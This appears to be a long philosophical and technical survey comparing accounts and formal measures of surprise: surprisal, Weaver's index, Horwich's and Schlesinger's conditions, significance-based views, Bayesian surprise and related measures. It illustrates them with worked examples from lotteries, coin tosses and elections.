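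Philosophers have disagreed about how important K is. Bostrom (2002), in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, lists it among Horwich's conditions, but Horwich told Baras in correspondence that the doubt is what matters and K is just one way it can arise. The disagreement is important because K is easy to abuse. Someone can always imagine a magician who is especially fond of 1642346124, so without a limit on which alternatives are allowed, every improbable sequence would count as surprising.

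Horwich's account correctly implies that the Robinsons' win is unsurprising to a stranger, because it gives a stranger no reason to suspect anything. It also explains a pair of cases in Bostrom's chapter. A given person has the same chance of winning one lottery with a billion tickets as of winning three lotteries with a thousand tickets each. Yet only the triple win surprises a stranger, because it makes them suspect that somebody rigged the draws.

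However, people can be surprised without doubting anything. Bostrom retells a counterexample by George Schlesinger in which a tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each. All three houses belonged to the same man, and he owned no others. The news is astonishing even though people still believe the tornado moved by chance. Likewise, if an infallible oracle had promised that the die was fair, rolling ten fives would be at least as surprising as without that promise.

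Baras defends Horwich against these cases by separating surprise from calling for an explanation. If the oracle is right about the die, the ten fives are a coincidence and nobody should look for a hidden cause, however amazed they are. Baras may rescue Horwich's conditions as an account of what calls for explanation, but does so by conceding that they are not an account of surprise.

### Improbable kinds and contradicted expectations

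Schlesinger proposed in 1991 that a surprising outcome is improbable in itself and also belongs to an improbable kind. Baras (2020), in *Calling for Explanation*, develops this into an account of what calls for explanation. The outcome must belong to a relevant type, and it must have been very unlikely that anything of that type would happen.

His example is a die that lands 12345612345612345612 in 20 rolls. There are about 3.7 million billion possible sequences, and only about 56,000 of them repeat a block of six or fewer rolls from start to finish, so the chance of rolling one of these orderly sequences is about 1 in 66 billion. The sequence 21454523332651115654 is just as improbable as the first, but nearly all sequences are similarly messy.

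The improbable kind need not be orderly. Baras imagines throwing a stone that lurches up, down, left and right at random. Its path has no pattern, but stones almost never take that kind of path. The tornado also belongs to an improbable kind, since storms very rarely destroy everything one person owns and nothing else.

The difficulty is that every improbable outcome belongs to some improbable type, as the Robinsons' win belongs to "wins by couples called John and Lisa Robinson". Schlesinger answered that working scientists recognise the relevant types at once, even if they cannot define them. Baras adds that people already rely on such judgments elsewhere. To estimate whether a healthy 51-year-old who seldom exercises will live another 11 years, an insurer has to decide which past cases resemble his. Insurers have no theory for choosing these cases, but they still make useful estimates.

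That is a fair defence of the idea that some types are better than others, but it is less useful for measuring surprise, because two researchers who choose different types will calculate different degrees of it. Ordinary types can also give the wrong answer. A left-handed dentist from Delaware very rarely wins the lottery, but a stranger won't be surprised when one does. Schlesinger's defender can say that this type is not relevant, but Baras himself admits that an account that can fit any verdict in this way gets little support from the cases it fits. A descriptive measure has somewhat better prospects, since experiments could find out which types people actually use.

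Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, also holds that improbability is necessary but not sufficient. On his view, a surprising outcome must contradict an expectation. As Baras sets it out, there must be some claim A such that

P(E | C) ≈ 0, P(A | C) is high, and P(A and E) = 0.

This explains the stone example well. People expect a thrown stone to follow a smooth arc, so they would be surprised by either a random lurch or an orderly zigzag.

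But Baras shows that the expectation requirement, as stated, adds nothing. Whenever E is very improbable, "not E" is very probable and contradicts E, so "not E" can always serve as A. Before the draw, for example, "the Robinsons will not win" had a probability of almost 1, and their win contradicted it.

Harker could reply that this is not an expectation in the ordinary sense. Nobody expects a series of die rolls *not* to come up 16423461244634562435, although people do expect a long sequence to look messy. But if people have expectations only about kinds of outcome, then Harker, like Schlesinger, needs a list of relevant kinds. Baras argues that, with a few further assumptions, the two accounts then pick out the same outcomes as surprising.

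Baras and Na'aman describe a case that challenges both. Suppose you buy half the tickets in a lottery with a very large prize, and you win. You had no more reason to expect to lose than to win, and winning was not improbable. They think a little surprise would still be fitting, because you could easily have missed out on a lot of money.

### Missing by more than expected

Shogenji (2018), in *Surprise, Inaccuracy and Explanation*, proposes a different kind of measure, based on how inaccurate a person's credences turn out to be. Any uncertain forecast will miss the truth by some amount, and a sensible forecaster knows this. What surprises her, on this account, is an inaccuracy she did not expect. To put a number on it, divide the actual inaccuracy by the expected inaccuracy:

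surprise at outcome x = I(x) / (p₁ × I(1) + p₂ × I(2) + … + pₙ × I(n)),

where I(x) is the inaccuracy of her credences if x happens.

The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each outcome's probability and the truth, which is 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. In a fair raffle with 1,000 tickets, the inaccuracy is 0.999 whichever ticket wins, so the expected inaccuracy is also 0.999. The ratio of actual to expected inaccuracy is 1, so no ticket is surprising. In the gamble with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the rare outcome has an inaccuracy of about 2 against an expected 0.002, and the ratio is 999.

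So far this resembles Weaver's index. But in the draw where 1,000 rare outcomes share half the probability, each of them has a reasonable inaccuracy ratio of 1.67, compared with about 500 on Weaver's index.

A measure based on inaccuracy can also take account of near misses. Four heads in four tosses has a probability of 0.0625, and exactly 53 heads in 100 tosses has a probability of 0.067, so their surprisals are almost the same. But someone who forecast about 50 heads in 100 tosses was nearly right. A version of the Brier score for ordered quantities, which penalises a forecast more the further it is from the truth, gives a ratio of 2.66 for the four heads and about 0.66 for the 53.

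The old problem returns when your sister wins a raffle with 1,000 tickets. If each ticket is a separate outcome, hers is like any other, and the ratio is 1. If the outcomes are "your sister wins" and "your sister does not win", the ratio is 999. The measure is as sensitive to grouping as Schlesinger's account is to types. The score for ordered quantities also requires us to decide when numbers are quantities and when they are only labels. If we treat the faces of a fair die as quantities, a six gets a ratio of 1.57 and a three only 0.54, but a six hardly seems three times as surprising.

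Shogenji also ties surprise closely to explanation, so that a surprising outcome calls for an explanation and a good explanation ends the surprise. Baras and Na'aman reject this link. They argue that someone who wins a million dollars in a million-ticket lottery is fittingly surprised, even if she knows that the draw was fair and there is nothing further to explain.

### Outcomes that matter to someone

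These additions all concern what a person believes or expects, and Baras and Na'aman add what she cares about. On their account, surprise at a fact is fitting if, and to the extent that, the person fittingly did not expect it and it is significant to her. They support this with variants of the Robinsons' win, each of which they find surprising although the win is no easier to expect than in the original case.

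| Variant | What is different | Kind of significance |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | The Robinsons are our friends or relatives, or we are the Robinsons | Personal |
| Vaccine | The Robinsons had vowed to give the prize to the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, and their money leads to one | Moral |
| Nostradamus | Centuries ago, Nostradamus predicted that a couple of that name would win exactly that sum | Epistemic: it is a reason to revise deeply held beliefs |
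| 5-3-3 | They won on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they ever bought, which they filled out at 5:33 pm | Aesthetic |

Horwich can explain the Nostradamus case, since a successful prophecy casts doubt on what we thought people could do. Schlesinger can probably explain the 5-3-3 case as an improbable kind of coincidence. It is less improbable than it looks, though, because anyone who searches a winner's life for matching numbers has many places to look. The Friends case is harder for Horwich, because a friend's win needn't make anyone suspicious.

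A friend's lottery win may surprise us because it is much less likely than a win by some stranger or other. Baras and Na'aman object that a win by the Jacobsons, a specific couple we don't know, is also much less likely than a win by some stranger or other, yet it surprises nobody. They are right, but this leaves open why we group the Jacobsons with the other strangers and keep our friends separate. Perhaps we group the winners this way because we care about our friends. Significance would then affect surprise by determining the groups, and how surprised we are could depend on the probability of the winner's group. For somebody with 50 friends in the lottery, each holding one ticket, a win by one of them would have a surprisal of 22.5 bits. For somebody who knows none of the players, "a stranger wins" would have a surprisal of zero.

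Baras and Na'aman add a clause to deal with another lottery, and it fits this reading well. Suppose you hold 900 of the tickets in a 1,000-ticket lottery and win with ticket 822. You shouldn't be surprised, since you were very likely to win. Without the added clause, though, their account seems to imply that you should be, because you could not have expected that particular ticket to come up and it has made you rich. Their solution is to make significance depend on how much an outcome matters compared with the alternatives, and ticket 822 matters no more to you than any of your other 899. The draw of ticket 822 has a surprisal of 9.97 bits, while "one of my tickets wins" has only 0.15.

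Even so, significance does not always determine the grouping. Baras and Na'aman describe a restaurant that advertises a new surprise every day, a dish not on the set menu. If you would enjoy every possible dish equally, it seems not to matter which one you get, and none is surprising. But they concede in a footnote that two dishes can be equally good in different ways. If that difference matters to you, today's curried tofu may be a surprise.

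On this account, surprise is also fitting only if the person values what the outcome affects and it is worth valuing. Someone who loves counting blades of grass is not fittingly surprised when a freak storm keeps her indoors, because counting grass does not merit her devotion. Surprise is also not fitting for a woman who hears of her brother's accident but doesn't care about him, although she is open to criticism for not caring. These conditions suit a normative account, but a descriptive measure would have to drop the requirement that things be worth valuing, because the grass-counter will be surprised even if her hobby doesn't meet it.

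### Surprise, or only joy?

Baras and Na'aman say that you would probably be much more surprised to win $1,000,000 than $1, even if the chance of winning was the same, and that this greater surprise would be fitting. If significance only determined how outcomes are grouped, the size of the prize would make no difference.

An anonymous referee suggested that the winner of the million is happier or more excited, but no more surprised. A similar objection applies to the original story. Perhaps the Robinsons' win merits a stranger's surprise, and we overlook this because it gives the stranger no reason for joy.

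Baras and Na'aman reply that surprise is an emotion and requires more than judging that something was unexpected. If the Robinsons' win merited great surprise, it would merit an intense feeling, even if that feeling were neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They find this implausible, as they do for the number of leaves on a tree. They also answer the referee that, because surprise is a feeling, it seems unfitting to feel it equally for $1 and for $1,000,000.

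The reply is convincing about the leaves, where there seems to be no feeling. It is weaker about the two prizes, because the referee can agree that surprise is a feeling and still hold that both winners are equally surprised, though one also feels great joy. To settle this, we would need a way to tell surprise apart from the emotions that come with it, and intuitions about lottery winners don't provide one.

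An experiment by Gendolla (1997), which Baras and Na'aman cite, at least rules out joy as an explanation, because the outcome was bad. Participants read about a student who had failed an exam. Those told that the exam was important to the student expected significantly more surprise than those told it was unimportant. This is some evidence that people connect significance with surprise, but the participants were predicting someone else's reaction and may have confused surprise with distress. They may also have assumed that a student who cared about the exam had worked harder for it and so was less likely to fail. Baras and Na'aman do not claim the result as support, because their account concerns when surprise is fitting, not when people predict it.

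### Weighing significance against unexpectedness

Even if significance does raise surprise, the account does not specify by how much. Outcomes that differ in only one respect are easy to compare. For example, winning €1,000,000 is more surprising in a million-ticket lottery than in a thousand-ticket one. But Baras and Na'aman find it difficult to judge whether winning €1,000,000 against 999 other tickets is more surprising than winning €1,000 against 999,999 others, and they acknowledge that their account offers no guidance.

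Turning the account into a measure requires supplying the missing rule, and different rules give opposite answers. If we multiply the surprisal by the prize in euros, the €1,000,000 win scores much higher, at about 10 million to 20,000. If we instead add the surprisal to the number of zeros in the prize, the €1,000 win scores higher, at 23 to 16. The account gives no reason to prefer either rule, though for a descriptive measure one could try to estimate the right trade-off from people's ratings.

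Comparisons between different kinds of significance may be even harder. Baras and Na'aman ask whether a best friend's €1,000,000 lottery win would be more surprising than an elephant on campus. They allow that there may be no common scale for such cases. Some things would then still merit more surprise than others, but numbers could not properly represent these degrees of surprise.

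## Is surprise better measured by how much beliefs change?

A television with no signal shows "snow", a flicker of random black and white dots. If a screen has 640 by 480 dots, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 307,200 bits, compared with 28 for the Robinsons' lottery win. Yet Baldi's *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (2002) calls snow "the most boring of all television programs".

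Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist, proposed that an outcome is surprising to the extent that it changes the observer's beliefs. When television snow first interrupts the news, a viewer has to give up what she believed about the picture, and she may suspect a storm, an earthquake or a military coup. Within seconds she expects random dots. Each new frame is as improbable as the last, but it no longer changes her beliefs, so its surprise on Baldi's measure is close to zero.

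Weaver's index also gives an unremarkable score to snow that a viewer has got used to. Weaver compared an outcome with other outcomes, while Baldi looked at the hypotheses the observer uses to predict outcomes.

### The divergence between prior and posterior

To put a number on a change of belief, Baldi used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity that gave the forecaster's expected loss from announcing something other than her real credence. For two sets of credences P and Q over the same hypotheses, it is

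D(P‖Q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ log₂(pₙ/qₙ).

The divergence of P from Q is a sum over hypotheses. Each hypothesis contributes its credence under P multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its credence under P to its credence under Q. A hypothesis with zero credence under P contributes nothing. Bayesian surprise is this divergence when P is an observer's credences before an outcome and Q is their credences after it.

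Suppose a friend tosses a coin ten times, and an observer has a credence of 0.99 that the coin is fair and 0.01 that it is double-headed. Ten heads could come from either coin, so their probability is 0.99/1024 + 0.01, or about 0.011, and their surprisal is 6.51 bits. The sequence HTTHTHHTHT could come only from the fair coin, so its probability is 0.99/1024 and its surprisal is 10.01 bits. Surprisal therefore ranks the messy sequence as more surprising, as it did with the dice in Baras's example.

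Ten heads raise her credence that the coin is double-headed from 0.01 to 0.912. The mixed sequence lowers it from 0.01 to zero. With the posterior as P and the prior as Q, the divergences are:

- for ten heads, 0.912 × log₂(0.912/0.01) + 0.088 × log₂(0.088/0.99) = 5.63 bits;
- for the mixed sequence, 1 × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits.

The order is now correct. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, a study of where people look on a screen, Itti and Baldi named the unit of this measure the "wow". One wow corresponds to a doubling of credence in a single hypothesis. The total is an average over the hypotheses, which is 5.63 wows for ten heads.

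It is easy to find out where the mixed sequence's ten bits went. By the updating rule, a hypothesis's posterior divided by its prior equals the probability it gave the outcome divided by the outcome's overall probability. Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives an identity that appears in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*:

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + remaining uncertainty.

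The remaining uncertainty is the average of the outcome's surprisal under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior credences. For ten heads, the sum is 5.63 + 0.88 = 6.51 bits. For the mixed sequence, it is 0.0145 + 10 = 10.01 bits. Nearly all the surprisal of the mixed sequence comes from the randomness of the tosses and would remain even if the observer had known from the start that the coin was fair.

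Baldi also showed that Bayesian surprise decreases as an observer learns. Suppose she treats every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 as equally credible, then sees heads on the first toss. His formula gives a surprise of 0.44 bits. If she has already seen 9 heads and 9 tails, the surprise from another head is 0.037 bits, and after 99 of each it is 0.0036 bits. The surprisal is 1 bit in all three cases.

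### Which set of credences comes first?

The divergence generally changes when P and Q swap places. Baldi's 2002 paper put the prior first. In that order, ten heads have a surprise of 3.39 bits. The mixed sequence has infinite surprise, because it lowers a credence of 0.01 to zero and the formula divides by that zero.

An infinite surprise is absurd here, because all that happened is that an almost certainly fair coin landed tails. The infinite value also depends on the trick coin always landing heads. If it lands heads 99% of the time instead, the prior-first figures are 3.26 bits for ten heads and 0.22 bits for the mixed sequence. Baldi thought that the lack of symmetry "does not matter in most cases" and that one could remove it by combining the two directions. That would not help in the original example, because the sum of the two divergences is also infinite.

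Papers differ on whether the prior or the posterior comes first in the formula. Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first, and they attribute the same choice to Baldi and Itti's *Of bits and wows* (2010). Itti and Baldi's study of gaze puts the posterior first, as do *Modeling the arousal potential* and *Mutual Information Surprise*. *Mutual Information Surprise* credits its version to Baldi's 2002 paper, but that paper puts the prior first. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check which order each one uses.

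Itti and Baldi describe their definition as the only consistent one. They argue that surprise requires uncertainty, which calls for probabilities, and that it depends on the observer's expectations, which calls for a prior and a posterior. This argument may show that a measure should compare the prior with the posterior, but it doesn't single out the Kullback-Leibler divergence, let alone one direction of it.

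A better argument for putting the posterior first comes from economics. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, asked which measures of information correspond to what a piece of news is worth to somebody who has a decision to make. They proved that these are exactly the measures that meet three conditions:

- news never contains a negative amount of information;
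- news that leaves beliefs unchanged contains none;
- the order in which a person receives two pieces of news makes no difference, on average, to the total.

The posterior-first divergence qualifies and is paired with entropy, in that the average Bayesian surprise equals the average fall in entropy. In the coin example, the entropy of the observer's credences is 0.081 bits before the tosses and averages 0.005 bits afterwards, so her average Bayesian surprise is 0.076 bits.

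This holds only on average. Ten heads *raise* the entropy of her credences from 0.08 to 0.43 bits, because she was almost sure the coin was fair and is now less sure which coin it is. Baldi considered using the change in entropy as his measure but rejected it because it can be negative.

Frankel and Kamenica's result is about the value of news, but people can be very surprised by news that has no value to them. Still, the posterior-first version is the safer of the two, because it stays finite whenever the observer already gave some credence to whatever she ends up believing.

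### Beliefs about what?

Bayesian surprise seems to solve the lottery problem. A stranger who reads about the Robinsons has no reason to change his beliefs about how the lottery works, so his Bayesian surprise is zero and all 28.1 bits of surprisal are noise.

But this assumes that his hypotheses are about how the lottery works. If they are instead "the Robinsons will win", "the Jacobsons will win" and so on, the news raises his credence in one of them from 1 in 292 million to 1, and his Bayesian surprise is the full 28.1 bits. In general, Bayesian surprise equals surprisal if every hypothesis settles what will happen. A frame of snow would have a Bayesian surprise as high as its surprisal for a viewer whose hypotheses were about the exact pattern of dots.

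The usual solution is to count only hypotheses about the process that produces the outcomes. Modirshanechi and colleagues build this into their framework, in which an observer has beliefs about hidden features of the environment and uses them to predict what she will see. This works well for coins and televisions, but less well for Mary, who was surprised when Bill walked into her office. She had to give up her belief that Bill was at a conference, which is a belief about a particular fact. If beliefs about where Bill is count, it is hard to say why beliefs about who won the lottery don't, so we still need a way to choose which hypotheses to list, just as we needed a way to choose how to group outcomes.

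*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Bayesian surprise as weighting a stimulus's predictability by its usefulness or relevance. This is true only if "relevance" means relevance to the listed hypotheses. A friend's lottery win is no more relevant than a stranger's to whether the draw was fair, so the measure cannot explain why the friend's win surprises us more.

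### Eighteen definitions

The person who trusted a forecast of sun and found snow in the street could be surprised because her prediction was wrong or because she may need to trust the forecast less in future. Modirshanechi and colleagues use this ambiguity to introduce their taxonomy. They start from ten measures, eight of which have two versions, making 18 definitions in all. For seven of the eight, the versions differ in whether the observer allows for a recent change in her environment. The two versions of confidence-corrected surprise differ in the starting credences with which the observer's beliefs are compared.

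They sort the definitions into four categories according to what each one measures:

- **Prediction surprise** is about how unlikely the outcome was, or how far it was from the predicted value. Surprisal and 1 − p belong here, as do simple prediction errors.
- **Change-point detection surprise** is about whether the environment has changed. The example is Bayes factor surprise.
- **Confidence correction surprise** takes account of how committed the observer was to her beliefs.
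- **Information gain surprise** is about how much the observer's beliefs changed. Bayesian surprise belongs here, together with postdictive surprise.

Earlier researchers had grouped the first three as "puzzlement" and called the fourth "enlightenment". Modirshanechi and colleagues speculate that the brain computes at least one measure from each category and uses them for different purposes. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether belief change is the single right measure of surprise.

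**Postdictive surprise**, which Kolossa and colleagues proposed in 2015, compares predictions instead of hypotheses:

postdictive surprise = D(new predictions‖old predictions).

Before the ten tosses, the observer's credence that a further toss would land heads was 0.505. It is 0.956 after ten heads and 0.5 after the mixed sequence. The postdictive surprise is 0.73 bits for ten heads and 0.00007 bits for the mixed sequence. Modirshanechi and colleagues again use the opposite order, which gives 1.26 and 0.00007 bits. Both values are finite because the observer still thinks that either side could come up. A change of belief that doesn't affect her predictions produces no postdictive surprise. If the drawer held two kinds of fair coin, finding out which kind this was would give her some Bayesian surprise but no postdictive surprise.

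**Bayes factor surprise** is for environments that can change without warning. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, test the observer's current beliefs against the ones she started with:

Bayes factor surprise = probability of the outcome on her original credences / probability of the outcome on her current credences.

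At the start the two sets of credences are the same, so the measure is 1 whichever sequence comes up. Suppose she has seen ten heads, there is a 1% chance that her friend has since swapped the coin for another from the same drawer, and the eleventh toss lands tails. Tails had a probability of 0.044 on her current credences and 0.495 on her original ones, so the Bayes factor surprise is 11.2.

The observer can use this number to calculate how likely it is that a swap has occurred. If c is the prior probability of a swap, m is c/(1 − c) and B is the Bayes factor surprise, the posterior probability of a swap is mB/(1 + mB). Here it is 0.10, up from 0.01. Liakoni and colleagues showed that the correct new beliefs are a weighted average of two updates. Updating her original credences gets weight 0.10, and updating her current ones gets weight 0.90.

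Surprisal and Bayes factor surprise can move in opposite directions. If a new coin from the drawer were just as unlikely to land tails as the old one, the surprisal of tails, allowing for a swap, would rise from 4.36 to 4.50 bits because tails would be less likely overall. The Bayes factor surprise would fall from 11.2 to 1 because tails would no longer be evidence of a swap. An experiment could use cases like this to distinguish the two measures. However, in most of the experimental designs that Modirshanechi and colleagues list, every outcome is equally probable given the original credences, so the two measures always rank outcomes in the same order of surprise.

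**Confidence-corrected surprise** comes from Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, who wanted a measure that reflects the observer's commitment to her beliefs. They compare her with a naive observer who began by giving every hypothesis equal credence:

confidence-corrected surprise = D(her credences before the outcome‖the naive observer's credences after it).

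After ten heads, the naive observer is 99.9% sure that the coin is double-headed. The confidence-corrected surprise is 9.82 bits for our observer, who started out 99% sure that the coin was fair, and 4.00 bits for somebody who started out undecided between the two coins.

In an environment that does not change, this measure equals surprisal plus prior-first Bayesian surprise minus the entropy of the observer's credences, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. For ten heads, that is 6.51 + 3.39 − 0.08 = 9.82 bits. Like prior-first Bayesian surprise, it has the drawback of giving the mixed sequence an infinite value.

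Bayes factor surprise and confidence-corrected surprise have an advantage if surprise is supposed to *cause* learning. Psychologists commonly say that surprise prompts people to revise their beliefs. If surprise is just the size of the revision, as in Bayesian surprise, this explanation is circular. The other two measures avoid this problem because an observer can work them out before she has settled on her new beliefs. Faraji and colleagues use confidence-corrected surprise to set how much weight new information gets. A defender of Bayesian surprise could reasonably answer that it measures the result of being surprised and was never meant as the cause, but would then have to give up the claim that it measures the reaction itself.

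### Squared changes of belief

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, wanted to explain why people enjoy mystery novels and sport. They measure the surprise of each moment as

u((change in credence 1)² + (change in credence 2)² + …),

where u is a function that rises ever more slowly. In their baseline version it is the square root, which makes surprise the ordinary straight-line distance between the old credences and the new. Ten heads move both of the observer's credences by 0.902, so the distance is 1.28. The mixed sequence moves both by 0.01, and the distance is 0.014.

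This measure is always finite and doesn't depend on which set of credences comes first. It also differs from the Kullback-Leibler divergence in how it treats small credences. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 and a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 are equally surprising on the distance measure, but the first has about eight times as much Bayesian surprise (0.244 bits against 0.029). As far as I know, intuition doesn't settle which measure is right, though people's ratings of how surprised they feel might.

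They apply the measure to two semifinals at the 2011 US Open tennis tournament. Novak Djokovic beat Roger Federer after Federer had held several match points, while Rafael Nadal dominated Andy Murray from the start. The estimated chances of winning changed much more during the first match, so it had more surprise. In their account, suspense comes before surprise because it depends on how much a spectator's beliefs might change in the next moment, whether or not they do.

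Ely and colleagues also allow some changes of belief to count for more than others. A reader may care much more about whether the hero is the murderer than about which of two minor characters is. Multiplying each squared change by a weight captures this difference and lets the measure account for the significance that Baras and Na'aman emphasise, though whoever uses the measure still has to supply the weights.

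The distance measure fails Frankel and Kamenica's test, although they helped propose it, because no measure of uncertainty falls, on average, by the distance that beliefs move. The squared distance passes because a form of variance does fall by that amount on average. People don't generally watch tennis to make better decisions, so failing the test is not a serious objection to a measure of entertainment.

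| Measure | Category in the taxonomy | Ten heads | Mixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Prediction | 6.51 bits | 10.01 bits |
| Bayesian surprise, posterior first | Information gain | 5.63 bits | 0.0145 bits |
| Bayesian surprise, prior first | Information gain | 3.39 bits | infinite |
| Postdictive surprise, new predictions first | Information gain | 0.73 bits | 0.00007 bits |
| Bayes factor surprise | Change-point detection | 1 | 1 |
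| Confidence-corrected surprise | Confidence correction | 9.82 bits | infinite |
| Distance between credences | Not among the 18 | 1.28 | 0.014 |

### Mutual information surprise

*Mutual Information Surprise*, published in August 2026, proposes a measure for machines that choose their own experiments, such as robotic chemistry laboratories. It concerns how well a system's inputs predict its outputs. The mutual information between the two is the entropy of the output minus the entropy that remains once the input is known. The new measure is the change in this quantity, as estimated from data, when m observations are added to an earlier n:

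mutual information surprise = estimate from n + m observations − estimate from n observations.

The estimate tends to drift upwards as data accumulate, even if nothing about the system has changed. The paper therefore derives a range for the change that one should expect with probability at least 1 − ρ:

log(m + n) − log n ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(m + n)/(m + n).

A change above this range indicates a sudden gain in understanding, which the paper calls enlightenment. A change below the range indicates that learning has stalled or gone backwards, which the paper calls frustration.

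In one set of simulations, the output was the remainder of the input divided by 10, and the system began with 100 observations of inputs between 0 and 30. The measure stayed inside its range as the system explored inputs up to 100. It fell below the range when the researchers replaced the new outputs with random digits, and rose above the range when inputs above 30 produced outputs that had never occurred before. Surprisal and postdictive surprise fluctuated erratically in these tests, and neither has a natural threshold for raising an alarm.

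This measure seems useful for monitoring whether a machine is learning, but it is a poor measure of felt surprise. It requires at least two new observations, whereas one look at Bill can surprise Mary. Faraji and colleagues had argued that a measure must apply to a single observation to explain how an organism responds to a single event. The measure also fell below its range when the system made the same observation 100 times, an experience that would bore most people.

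### Surprise without a change of mind

The 2009 version of Itti and Baldi's paper, *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, says that an observation is surprising only if it substantially affects the observer's beliefs, no matter how rare it is. The main objection to Bayesian surprise is that people can be astonished by a coincidence, dismiss it as a fluke, and keep exactly the same beliefs.

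Suppose the observer's credence that the coin is fair is 0.999999. After ten heads, her credence that it is double-headed is still about 0.001, and her Bayesian surprise is 0.009 bits. The first head from a coin of completely unknown bias gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.28 bits when the posterior is the first argument of the KL divergence. The measure therefore implies that this single head is about thirty times as surprising as ten heads in a row from a coin she trusts, and that is hard to believe.

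*Mutual Information Surprise* gives an example from physics, the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for a particle of its class. One such observation would barely shift an estimate of particle lifetimes based on a great deal of earlier data, so its Bayesian surprise would be small. This example is less convincing than the coin. Physicists who gave some credence to an unknown kind of particle could have changed their minds a great deal, even if their estimate for the known kinds stayed the same. (Hypotheses that nobody has thought of are a separate difficulty.)

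A Bayesian can reply that beliefs may change and then change back. The original observer starts with a credence of 0.01 that the coin is double-headed. Ten heads raise it to 0.912, a Bayesian surprise of 5.63 bits. She then examines the coin, finds a head on one side and a tail on the other, and her credence drops to zero, which adds 3.50 bits. Her last credence is close to her first, so comparing only those two gives 0.0145 bits. But she was surprised along the way, and the measure includes that surprise if we apply it at each step.

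This is a good reply for anyone who was briefly suspicious. It doesn't cover the person who learned from an infallible oracle that the coin is fair, or the people who heard about the tornado that destroyed one man's three houses and never doubted that it moved by chance. These cases count against both Horwich's account and Bayesian surprise, which are similar in this respect. The Bayesian could insist that such people do waver, briefly and without reflection. But then the credences that produce surprise are not the ones people would report or bet on, so a researcher needs an independent way to measure them. Otherwise, she could explain any reaction by assuming credences that fit it.

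Another option is confidence-corrected surprise. For an observer who is certain that the coin is fair, Bayesian surprise is zero for both sequences, but confidence-corrected surprise is 10.0 bits for ten heads and zero for the mixed sequence. This matches most people's reactions much better because the measure depends on what ten heads would mean to somebody without her certainty, but it therefore no longer measures how much *her* beliefs change.

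This measure also depends on which hypotheses the naive observer considers. If they include the hypothesis that the coin always produces HTTHTHHTHT, the mixed sequence also gets 10.0 bits. Nobody would include that hypothesis, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

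## What do these measures require of the agent?

Someone has to supply the inputs before the surprise of an outcome can be computed. *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents* (Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso, 2004) describes an election in which candidates A, B and C have probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 of winning. Suppose a voter has these credences and C wins.

| Measure | What it needs | Value when C wins |
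|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | One probability, that of the outcome | 4.32 bits |
| Contrast measure | Two probabilities, those of the outcome and of the most probable alternative | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Weaver's index | The probability of every outcome | 9.3 |
| Tail probability | The probability of every outcome, and a rule for which outcomes are more extreme | 0.05, or 4.32 bits |
| Bayes factor surprise | The outcome's probability on her current credences and on her original ones | Unknown |
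| Bayesian surprise | A list of hypotheses, her prior in each, and the probability each gives to the outcome (its likelihood) | Unknown |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | Everything Bayesian surprise needs, and a naive observer's starting credences | Unknown |

The contrast measure needs slightly more than two numbers, because the voter must also know that no candidate is more probable than A. But she can know this without having an exact credence for each of the other candidates.

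The voter's three credences aren't enough to calculate her Bayesian surprise, which also depends on the beliefs behind them. She might be 90% sure that the polls are sound, and give C a 1% chance if they are and a 41% chance if they are badly wrong. Her credence in C is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05. C's win raises her credence that the polls are wrong from 0.1 to 0.82, a Bayesian surprise of 2.07 bits. Another voter trusts the polls just as much but gives C a 5% chance whether or not they are wrong. C's win doesn't change her credence that the polls are wrong, so her Bayesian surprise is zero. The surprisal is 4.32 bits for both voters because, as Modirshanechi and colleagues note, it depends on a person's beliefs only through the probability they gave the outcome.

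That one probability usually comes from hypotheses too. Suppose someone has seen the symbols ABABABAB and the next one is B. If she tracks only how often each symbol appears, and began with every frequency equally credible, B has a probability of 0.5 and a surprisal of 1 bit. If she tracks which symbol follows which, she has seen B followed by A three times and never by another B, so B has a probability of 0.2 and a surprisal of 2.32 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a model in which people track what follows what even when the experimenter chooses each symbol independently, an assumption that helps explain many experimental results. A researcher who assumed that participants believed the symbols were independent could therefore compute the wrong surprisal for them.

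### Outcomes nobody considered

Ortony and Partridge (1987), in *Surprisingness and Expectation Failure*, argued that people can be surprised by events about which they had formed no expectation, such as a brick coming through the window while they watch television. They thought it unrealistic to suppose that anyone with things to do is also "randomly spawning inferences about unrelated and improbable possibilities". Foster and Keane, in *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs*, quote this remark and call the difficulty posed by such events the "missing-expectations problem". They contrast these events with a coin toss, where anyone can foresee both outcomes.

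The probabilities on the man's list of outcomes already add up to 1, so if the brick is not on the list, its probability is zero. Its surprisal and Weaver index are then infinite. Bayesian surprise is undefined, because when every hypothesis gives the brick zero probability, the updating rule requires dividing zero by zero. The contrast measure and 1 − p stay finite, but they give a brick in the living room the same score as a pink elephant or any other unlisted outcome.

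Macedo and colleagues suggest capping surprisal at 10 bits and dividing it by 10, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Any event less probable than 1 in 1,024 then counts as maximally surprising. The forecaster's rain scores 0.66. The brick and the Robinsons' lottery win both score 1, so the scale doesn't distinguish between them.

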